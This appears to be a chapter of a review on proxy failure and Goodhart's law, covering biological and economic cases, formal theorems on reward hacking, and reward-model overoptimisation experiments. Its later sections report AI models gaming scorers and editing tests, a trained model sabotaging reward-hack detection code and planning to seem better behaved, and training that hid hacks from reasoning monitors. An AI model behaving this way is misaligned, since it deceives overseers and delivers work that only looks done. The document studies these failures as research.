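John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, ask under what conditions proxies fail in any system. They describe every case in terms of a regulator with a goal, the agents it influences, and the proxy it uses to reward or select them. In one case, the regulator is a company that paid its typists by the keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. In another, it is a mother opossum, whose newborns race to her teats. A biologist reported in 1920 that he had watched 18 newborns reach a pouch with 13 teats. Those that arrive late die, so the race works as a test of quality, and marsupials have evolved to be born with exceptionally strong forearms. A weak newborn that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one without trying to game the test.

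John and colleagues propose that a pressure towards proxy failure arises when two conditions hold:

- The regulator gives feedback based on the proxy, and this has consequences for the agents.
- The system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal.

Pressure doesn't always lead to failure. A firm that pays bonuses for the wrong things loses money, so it has a reason to change the bonuses and may go bankrupt if it doesn't. Some proxies are also so closely tied to the goal that they are nearly impossible to fake. The paper predicts the worst failures where nothing puts pressure on the regulator itself, as in some public institutions.

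Several of the twenty commentaries published with the article questioned whether anyone can say what the goal is. Nonacs, for example, argued that a peahen's goal may simply be to have sons that attract mates. If so, choosing a male with a showy tail serves that goal, and no proxy has failed. John and colleagues replied that a proxy fails only relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agents. This is a reasonable answer for AI, where developers can usually say what they wanted. In biology it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can often turn a failure into a success by choosing a different goal.

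Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, thought the goal itself is often the problem. No measure can fully capture justice or safety, and institutions can last for centuries on the illusion that they achieve them. In his view, the rat bounty in Hanoi failed because the French were trying to build an ideal France in the tropics, which was impossible. The reply accepts that some goals should be abandoned, but does not accept that abstract goals in general should be.

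Burns, a psychologist, compared proxies with the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. Doctors can choose a treatment for heart-attack patients with at most three yes-or-no questions, and such rules don't seem to get worse with use. He suggested that this is because doctors and hospitals want much the same thing, so the way to fix a failing proxy may be to align people's goals instead of finding a better measure. John and colleagues agreed for cases where there is common ground to find, but noted that appeals to professional pride can't work on an embryo.

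Haig, a biologist, pointed out that clear measures are easier to game. For example, students can game a detailed marking scheme more easily than a teacher's overall impression, but relying on an overall impression gives the teacher more freedom to mark unfairly.

The most useful result of the exchange was a distinction, missing from the original article, between open and closed proxy failures. An open failure comes from a measure that was poor from the start, like people's own reports of what they eat, and a closed one from a measure that optimisation has made worse, like the rat tails. Relying more heavily on the measure may help in an open failure but will usually do harm in a closed one.

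### The two cases compared

| Classification | Chatbot that flatters its raters | Coding agent that edits the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Four mechanisms | Causal, possibly extremal as well | Causal: it sets the measure directly |
| Manheim: other agents | None needed; adversarial optimisation if the chatbot exploits what it knows about the raters | Goal co-option, if the coding agent counts as the developers' opponent |
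| Wang and colleagues: what it exploits | Surface features, or representations if it slants whole arguments | Environment |
| John and colleagues: open or closed | Both | Closed |

The two cases need very different remedies, though they look alike under the four mechanisms because something other than good work raises the score in both. Developers can keep the tests where the coding agent can't change them, or score its work with a clean copy of the tests. Raters have to read the chatbot's answers, so developers have to change what earns a good rating, perhaps by giving raters the relevant facts before they choose.

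The scheme of Wang and colleagues is the best place to start for a developer with a particular failure to fix, because it identifies the part that needs changing. It also separates two kinds of flattery. Wang and colleagues expect simple penalties to work on stock phrases of agreement, but not on answers that leave out the evidence against the user's view. However, the scheme's levels are a poor guide to how hard a failure is to fix. Editing tests belongs to the most advanced level but has a fairly simple fix, whereas flattery usually belongs to the lowest and may be much harder to remove.

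Researchers also disagree about intent. Manheim uses the terms adversarial optimisation and goal co-option only for cases with an opponent. John and colleagues regard the causal and adversarial mechanisms as functionally equivalent, because they differ only in how the proxy is optimised. During training, their view seems right for both cases. If developers block one way of cheating, further training may produce another, whether or not the system has goals of its own. After training, intent matters more, because a fixed habit of flattery won't adapt to a new check.

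Whether a failure is open or closed affects whether to keep optimising. The raters preferred agreement before anyone trained the chatbot, so their ratings were partly a poor measure from the start, and better ratings would help. Training then made those ratings a worse guide to quality, which is a reason to stop earlier. The coding agent's tests may have been a good measure until the agent could gain by changing them. More training on the same set-up would only reinforce its editing of the tests.

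Even if the test files are safe, the coding agent may write a program that only returns memorised answers. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the failure is then in representations rather than the environment, and the developers need tests that the agent has never seen.

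## When optimising an imperfect proxy must make things worse

Several groups have tried to work out mathematically when optimising an imperfect proxy is certain to fail. Some of their theorems show that it eventually has to do harm, while others show only that it could. The results usually differ because the theorems rest on different assumptions.

### Leaving something out

Suppose a delivery firm cares about two things: *a*, how many parcels it delivers, and *b*, how safely its drivers drive. Both cost money, and the firm has a budget of 10:

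*a* + *b* ≤ 10 and V = ln *a* + ln *b*.

The logarithms mean that the more the firm has of either, the less an extra unit is worth, and that running out of either is disastrous. Parcels are easy to count, so the firm optimises the proxy U = *a*.

The firm starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, where V is 2.3. Part of the budget is unspent, so the firm can raise *a* to 5 without changing *b*. V rises to 3.2, the highest value possible. After that, every extra parcel reduces safety. V falls to 2.8 at *a* = 8 and to 2.2 at *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, which is lower than at the start. As *a* rises from 9 towards 10, *b* approaches 0 and V falls without limit.

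Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this pattern is quite general. In their model, V increases with each of several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy U increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that U includes, and raise U, so the state would not be final.

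This need not be bad, since the ignored attribute may not be worth what must be given up for it, as in Neth's example of a harmless proxy. The main theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness. Roughly, for any given level of V, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to states that are either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes V below any given level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

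To see why, pick a level of V. Compactness ensures that U has a maximum among the possible states at or above that level. The optimiser can still raise U by taking a little more from an ignored attribute. Once U exceeds that maximum, V must be below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, given some technical assumptions, sufficiently strong diminishing returns ensure compactness. The delivery firm fits the theorem if one measures its two attributes on a logarithmic scale.

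Neth accepts the proofs but doubts that compactness captures what goes wrong. One problem is that attributes often have floors. If the law kept *b* from falling below 2, the firm would end up at *a* = 8 and V would be 2.8, higher than at the start. With a floor of 1, V would end up lower than at the start. The theorem covers floors that are low enough, but it doesn't establish whether real floors are that low.

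Compactness also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Compressing the firm's V into the range from 0 to 1 would not change the ranking of states. The firm would make the same mistake, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Neth's replacement is a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some ignored attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. By the earlier result, an optimiser that reaches its final state then makes things worse than they are today. The firm meets this condition with a floor of 1 but not with a floor of 2. This seems a better account of proxy failure because it needs only a ranking of states and allows for floors. However, it still describes only where optimisation ends, not how soon the damage begins.

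Neth's other objection is that a proxy may respond to every attribute and merely be simpler than the goal. For example, someone who knows that two things matter, but not how much each matters, might give them equal weight. The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't cover such proxies, so they leave open whether including everything that matters is enough to keep optimisation from making things worse.

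Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that it isn't. Suppose the delivery firm counts both attributes but gives parcels nine times their proper weight:

U = 9 ln *a* + ln *b*.

The maximum is at *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, where V is again only 2.2. With three times the proper weight, the firm would stop at *a* = 7.5 and V would be 2.9, so the size of the error matters.

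The general theorem applies when the attributes are bounded. Optimising a proxy that increases with every attribute leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Every point on the frontier is optimal for some proxy of this kind, so how bad the outcome can be depends on the worst point on the frontier. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. With some weightings, its best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. Such a proxy still rules out pure waste, which many proxies don't.

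### One wrong value out of four

Cross and colleagues ask whether a proxy can pass a test and still be catastrophic, meaning that any optimiser pursuing it with ever more power ends up with the lowest possible V. They suppose that passing the test guarantees that the proxy gives the right value in all but a small share of states.

In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Turning delays a train, and if both turn, they crash.

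| What the trains do | True value | Value according to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states. A weak optimiser that chose almost at random would do little worse than before, but one that reliably picks the highest-scoring state will crash the trains.

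The theorem generalises this to a world with any finite number of states, *N*, each with a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the true values are not all the same and no state is perfect, with a value of exactly 1. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if the test tolerates a share of errors of at least 1/*N*, which means a single error is enough. As in the railway example, the proof gives the worst state a proxy value of 1. If *k* states are perfect, the proxy usually has to undervalue all of them as well, which raises the threshold to (*k* + 1)/*N*.

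The threshold soon becomes impossible to meet in practice. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a test would have to rule out an error rate of less than 0.1 per cent. In a world that varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough, because the proof can always add a spike to the true values at the worst state that is too thin for the test to detect.

These theorems show what could happen. Cross and colleagues point out that their spike is not a natural proxy and that they have not shown how likely training is to produce a catastrophic one. In the junction example, if one of the four values were picked at random and replaced by a random number between 0 and 1, the agent would crash the trains only about one time in 40, because the value replaced would have to be the crash's and the new number would have to exceed 0.9.

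Even random errors are more likely to mislead an optimiser when there are more states to choose from. Suppose that a proxy gives random values to 1 per cent of a million states and that no true value exceeds 0.9. At least one of those 10,000 random values will almost certainly be higher than 0.9, so a perfect optimiser will pick a state that the proxy is wrong about. That state is in effect chosen at random, so its true value will be average rather than the worst possible. This would still be a serious failure if most states are bad.

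### Why unhackable proxies are rare

A developer might demand less than perfect accuracy and ask only that raising U never lowers V. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied which proxies meet this standard. Write J_U(*π*) for the total proxy reward that a policy *π* can expect, and J_V(*π*) for the total true reward. The two reward functions are **hackable** if there are two available policies, *π* and *π*′, such that

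J_U(*π*) < J_U(*π*′) and J_V(*π*) > J_V(*π*′).

Switching from *π* to *π*′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values it less. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot simply cleans a room or doesn't. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so even if it leaves out the kitchen, the owner is no worse off.

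This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic one day in ten earns an average of 0.1 a day on the proxy and is worth the same to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns nothing on the proxy but is worth 1 a day to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the robot can vary its probabilities freely. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy leads to it. If one plots policies by these frequencies, the policies with equal J_U lie on parallel planes, and so do those with equal J_V. Unless the two sets of planes line up, some small change to the policy raises one score and lowers the other. Considering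 only policies that are already close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible among them.

If the robot has only a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses the order of two policies. The two must tie just before their order reverses. A proxy that ranks them equally loses some information but never reverses the true order of any two policies.

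The definition is so strict that a pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if they disagree only slightly, or only about policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes. The proxy is hackable because some conceivable policy would score badly at washing dishes but solve climate change, but this is not a practical concern because training would never find that policy. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim that these rewards are hackable much better than the claim that they cannot be safely optimized.

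*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers usually worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In traffic control, for instance, a proxy would be hackable if optimising it made total commuting time longer than it is with human drivers. Small disagreements between the proxy and the true reward no longer make the proxy hackable, so it becomes possible to prove that a proxy is not hackable in this sense, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does for its repaired proxies.

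### When large errors are common

None of these theorems depends on how often errors of different sizes occur. In the programming test, where U = V + X and the error X had nothing to do with V, higher scorers were still better programmers on average because the errors followed a bell curve. This can change if enormous errors are more common.

Suppose the test has no errors except a bug that affects one applicant in a thousand and adds a random number of points, up to a million. If 100 people apply, the bug probably affects none of them, and the company hires the best programmer. If a million people apply, the bug affects about a thousand, and the top scorer is almost certainly whoever gained the most points from it. That person is only an average programmer, so the company would have done better with fewer applicants.

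A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but the bell curve is light-tailed. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually only one of them is very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* to show that if X has a heavy tail and V a sufficiently lighter one, selecting for ever higher U eventually brings the average of V back to what it was without selection. If instead the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V rises without limit.

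The effect of optimising a proxy depends on whether the goal, V, or the error, X, has the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies the case in which both follow power laws. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation between U and V among the very top scorers approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. If X has a much heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, the paper suggests a rough rule of selecting no less than the top 14 per cent, even with a correlation of 0.99.

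As long as X is independent of V, heavy-tailed errors can at worst cancel the benefit of selection, leaving the company with an average applicant, as if it had hired at random. The company can do worse than that only if the errors are related to V. *On Goodhart's law* constructs an example in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V, yet selecting for higher U eventually drives the average V of the selected options down without limit.

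The paper also simulates a recommender system that changes its users' tastes. The designers' test underestimates how strongly exposure changes them. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The model is deliberately simple, and the paper doesn't offer it as strong evidence about real recommenders.

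### Why staying close to the original model may not help

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. Training then aims for the policy *π* that maximises

E[U(*π*)] − *β* D(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *π*₀ is the original policy and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

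D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)).

The penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward model is fairly accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

Suppose that the original model earns a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so it earns more than 1,000 about once in a billion answers. If a modified model does this 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 10 or more, while D is only about 0.15. If it instead earns more than a million once in 100,000 answers, the average again rises by at least about 10, but D is only about 0.0003. Continuing in this way can raise the average reward by any amount with almost no penalty. With bell-shaped errors, the penalty for the same gain would grow as the rewards became more extreme.

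If V is light-tailed, a tiny D also means that V's average has hardly changed, so almost all of the extra reward must be error. Even under a strong penalty, a policy can therefore score extremely well on U while being no better than the original on V.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which might still improve V. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and the results mostly pointed to light ones. A search for answers with unusually high rewards found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 for an extra reward of less than 0.03. But the search covered only a small part of the possible answers, and other reward models may differ.

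If V and X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets V grow without limit. Yet experiments have found that V eventually falls when developers optimise hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on V, and they give an example in which a little dependence is enough. In it, V follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy is exactly right except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a bell-shaped error that averages zero. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only those have errors. Selecting for higher U eventually brings V back to its average of 0, even though neither V nor the error has a heavy tail.

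This makes the theorems hard to use as a safety test. A developer can look at the distribution of rewards, but can't find out whether errors depend on V without measuring V.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They call an objective consequentialist if it rewards outcomes, whatever actions led to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

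Marklund and colleagues start by comparing two robots. One has random controls, so it falls over and lies there harmlessly. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random function of its camera images, so it would probably rearrange the world into something terrible for people. An incompetent agent is therefore safer than a very competent one with an arbitrary goal. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the levels these two agents reach.

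They prove that an agent which fully optimises its proxy can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

(1/*p*) × D

bits of information about the true goal. Here *p* is the highest chance that any particular outcome will turn out to be achievable, and D is a divergence that roughly measures how hard it is to single out a safe outcome.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The designer doesn't know which one when writing the objective, but the agent will find out and pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. To be safe in general, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in most of the million groups, so the designer has to supply information about all of them.

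Suppose that an arbitrary goal leads to an average value of about 0.001 and that the safety threshold is 0.5. D is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million choices, which is not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more information. For a coding agent that runs software in a business, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

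The argument depends on how far the designer can generalise. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues recognise that this is clearly false of human goals. They imagine an agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch each loophole once someone notices it, but can't list them all in advance. However, a single rule like "leave the safety systems alone" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

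A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes that all have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly reduces the information needed, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. That assumption seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent can nearly always find some way to run a grid without touching the safety systems, even if most particular ways are unavailable. For such a group *p* is close to 1, and in the example above the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 4. Since the theorem gives only a minimum, this wouldn't show that a safe objective is easy to write, but the argument would no longer show that writing one is impractical.

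Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result in the same model, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent is penalised for straying from a set of harmless policies, some of which are better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of penalty lead to better results than the harmless policies alone. A small amount of information can help the agent choose between safe options even if using it to choose among all policies would be disastrous. This doesn't contradict Kwa and colleagues, because the model has finitely many policies and bounded rewards, so nothing in it is heavy-tailed. However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength of penalty, and the improvement could be very small.

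### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The strongest conclusions are about an optimiser that maximises without limit, can reach every relevant state, and pursues a fixed proxy. No real system fits this description exactly.

Developers often limit training by stopping it early or penalising large changes, and they usually deploy the result with its parameters frozen. As Marklund and colleagues note, a frozen system is not explicitly optimising its training objective, though it might behave as if it were. These are good reasons not to read the theorems as predictions about every trained model. They are less reassuring about future models, because Neth expects the optimisation pressure in training to keep increasing. A frozen agent can also optimise while it runs, for example by trying hundreds of programs until one passes the tests.

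Real systems can't reach every state either. An agent that controls one railway junction can't do much harm elsewhere, and laws or other people may stop an ignored attribute from falling very far. Theorems about the best of all possible states may therefore greatly overstate the danger. But this protection depends on what the system can do and what its developers let it control, so a proxy that was safe for one model could become unsafe for a more capable successor.

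The assumption of a fixed proxy is the easiest to relax, and relaxing it can reverse the conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that V can keep rising if people regularly update the proxy to count whatever currently does the most good per unit of resources. The delivery firm would reward parcels until *a* reaches 5 and then stop. If *a* is already above 5, it would reward safety instead. The proof requires that the optimiser never destroys resources for nothing and that it works slowly compared with the updates. Without the first requirement, the optimiser might wreck safety to deliver one more parcel, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

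Neth objects that choosing the right updates requires measuring how much each attribute matters, and that people use proxies because they can't easily measure this. An easier plan is to stop optimising whenever V starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether V is rising or falling. Even that may be hard to tell if the harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes. Developers can revise a reward between training runs, but if they leave it fixed during a run, the system may optimise it very hard before they see the results.

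## What experiments on trained models show

The theorems don't establish how soon optimisation starts to do harm in practice. Finding out is expensive because an experimenter has to measure V as well as U. If V is human judgement, that means paying people to judge answers at every stage of training. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found a way to avoid this expense, and researchers still build on their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

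### A gold standard made of software

Gao and his co-authors replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as V. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons and used each as a proxy, U. This let them optimise a language model against a proxy and check the gold score at any point at almost no cost.

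They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to the same request and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, so the language model itself never changes. The other way was reinforcement learning, which does change it. In both cases they measured optimisation by

*d* = √D(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4.

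The gold score rose at first and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted it well:

best-of-*n*: V = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: V = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

V starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, *α* is how fast the answers improve at first, and *β* is how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

Suppose *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1 in the best-of-*n* formula. V is 1.6 at *d* = 2, peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, then falls to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and 0 at *d* = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than with no optimisation. These values simplify the arithmetic but aren't realistic, since reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* sampling would take about 200 billion answers to each request. If *β* is 0.2 instead, the peak comes at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the maximum gain is only 1.25.

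After its peak, the gold score declines more slowly with reinforcement learning than with best-of-*n*. Best-of-*n* loses its whole gain when *d* reaches twice its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times. But *d* is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

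The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to *n* = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting data they had already seen. *β* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so they could predict roughly how high the gold score would get with a proxy of a given size. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

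Reassuringly, a larger language model was no better at exploiting the proxy. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same *d* and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

The paper attributes the fall in V mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Bell-shaped noise unrelated to V can't cause the fall, because V would then keep rising with U, as it did for the programming test.

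### What later work confirmed and changed

The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of human judges. The experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its judge, but not how far a human judge departs from V. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and the paper cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The experiment can't detect this kind of failure because it defines good answers as those the gold model scores highly. Real overoptimisation could therefore begin earlier than it does in the curves. The proxies also had the same basic design as the gold model, so they may have shared more quirks with it than they would with a human judge.

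Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs in some newer training methods, which learn from people's choices directly, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, and its error was about half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

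The 2022 paper found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the optimised policy stays within a divergence K of the original, the average gain in V can't exceed

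*σ* √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request.

Each of the two terms sets a limit. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, and picking it produces a divergence of about ln *n*, which gives the limit from K. The data set the other limit because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about the rest. At most, the data can be used to find the best of those 2*M* answers, or of the fraction *p* of them that are relevant. Once K reaches about ln(*pM*), further optimisation brings no gain and risks overoptimising.

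To test this, Aouad and his co-authors used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 answers per request. The peak rose linearly with √(ln *M*), as predicted. This improvement is very slow, since increasing *M* 500-fold raised √(ln *M*) by only about 40 per cent. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was a little looser.

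The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted almost as well as its square root, and only the larger proxies clearly favoured the square root. The theory also sets an upper limit on the gain but does not predict how far V falls after the peak. The judge was still software, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work. Four years of follow-up have therefore confirmed the shape of the curves without closing this gap, which the first paper acknowledged.

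### Models that exploit their tests

A unit test that checks only the final result is a proxy, as a reward model is. Wang and colleagues observe that people often assume unit tests are safer, because they check facts instead of predicting opinions.

In June 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that leading models were exploiting such scorers in its own evaluations. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1 per cent). METR thought the difference probably arose because RE-Bench lets the model read its scoring program. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and returned that.

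*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the write-up of a one-week course project, describes an independent check on one of these tasks, in which the model has to speed up a training program. o3 hacked the task in all ten runs, as judged by another language model. Clearer instructions made no difference, but telling o3 more about the situation it was supposed to be in reduced the count to three in ten. Ten runs is a small sample, but the drop is too large to put down to luck.

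*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares several models in four scenarios, including adaptations of METR's tasks and of a chess game in which a model can cheat instead of playing. o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to, followed by o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 hacked more than both its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and its successor, Claude Opus 4. So hacking did not simply increase with each new model, as one might expect if it depended only on capability.

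### When cheating spreads

A model that cheats on coding tests is a nuisance to people who need working code. In November 2025 Anthropic, working with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published evidence of a wider problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks whose tests they knew a model could cheat on.

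The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways that training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, in about half of the cases its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted as an agent. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

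To explain why cheating on a test could lead to sabotage, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which exploits scorers learns a general lesson, that satisfying the evaluator is different from doing the task and often easier. That would explain why a hack learned on one task turns up on others. It explains sabotage less well, because spoiling a detection tool earned no reward.

Another result of the study favours a different explanation. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as ever, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. When cheating breaks the instructions, a model may learn that it is the kind of system that does forbidden things, and sabotage fits that pattern. Zvi similarly argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that a model can learn how to do something without becoming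 disposed to do it, provided that the training keeps the two distinct. He doubts that this would fully work for a sufficiently advanced system.

The study is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the company's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up the study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and found part of the effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code, data and trained models, which makes their version much easier to check.

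### Training that hid the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it can be good evidence. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. Monitors were also more reliable when the reasoning was more complex.

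Going further and penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating is risky, and Google's analysis of one training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning suggests why. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. In the first two rows below, 100 is the level at the start of training.

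| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Features associated with hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a 61 per cent improvement, while the solutions were getting worse. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features in the second row, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 89 of which the model mentioned in its reasoning, there were 126 by the end, of which it mentioned 80. On that assumption, the number of hacks it mentioned fell by only about 10 per cent, while the number it left out roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

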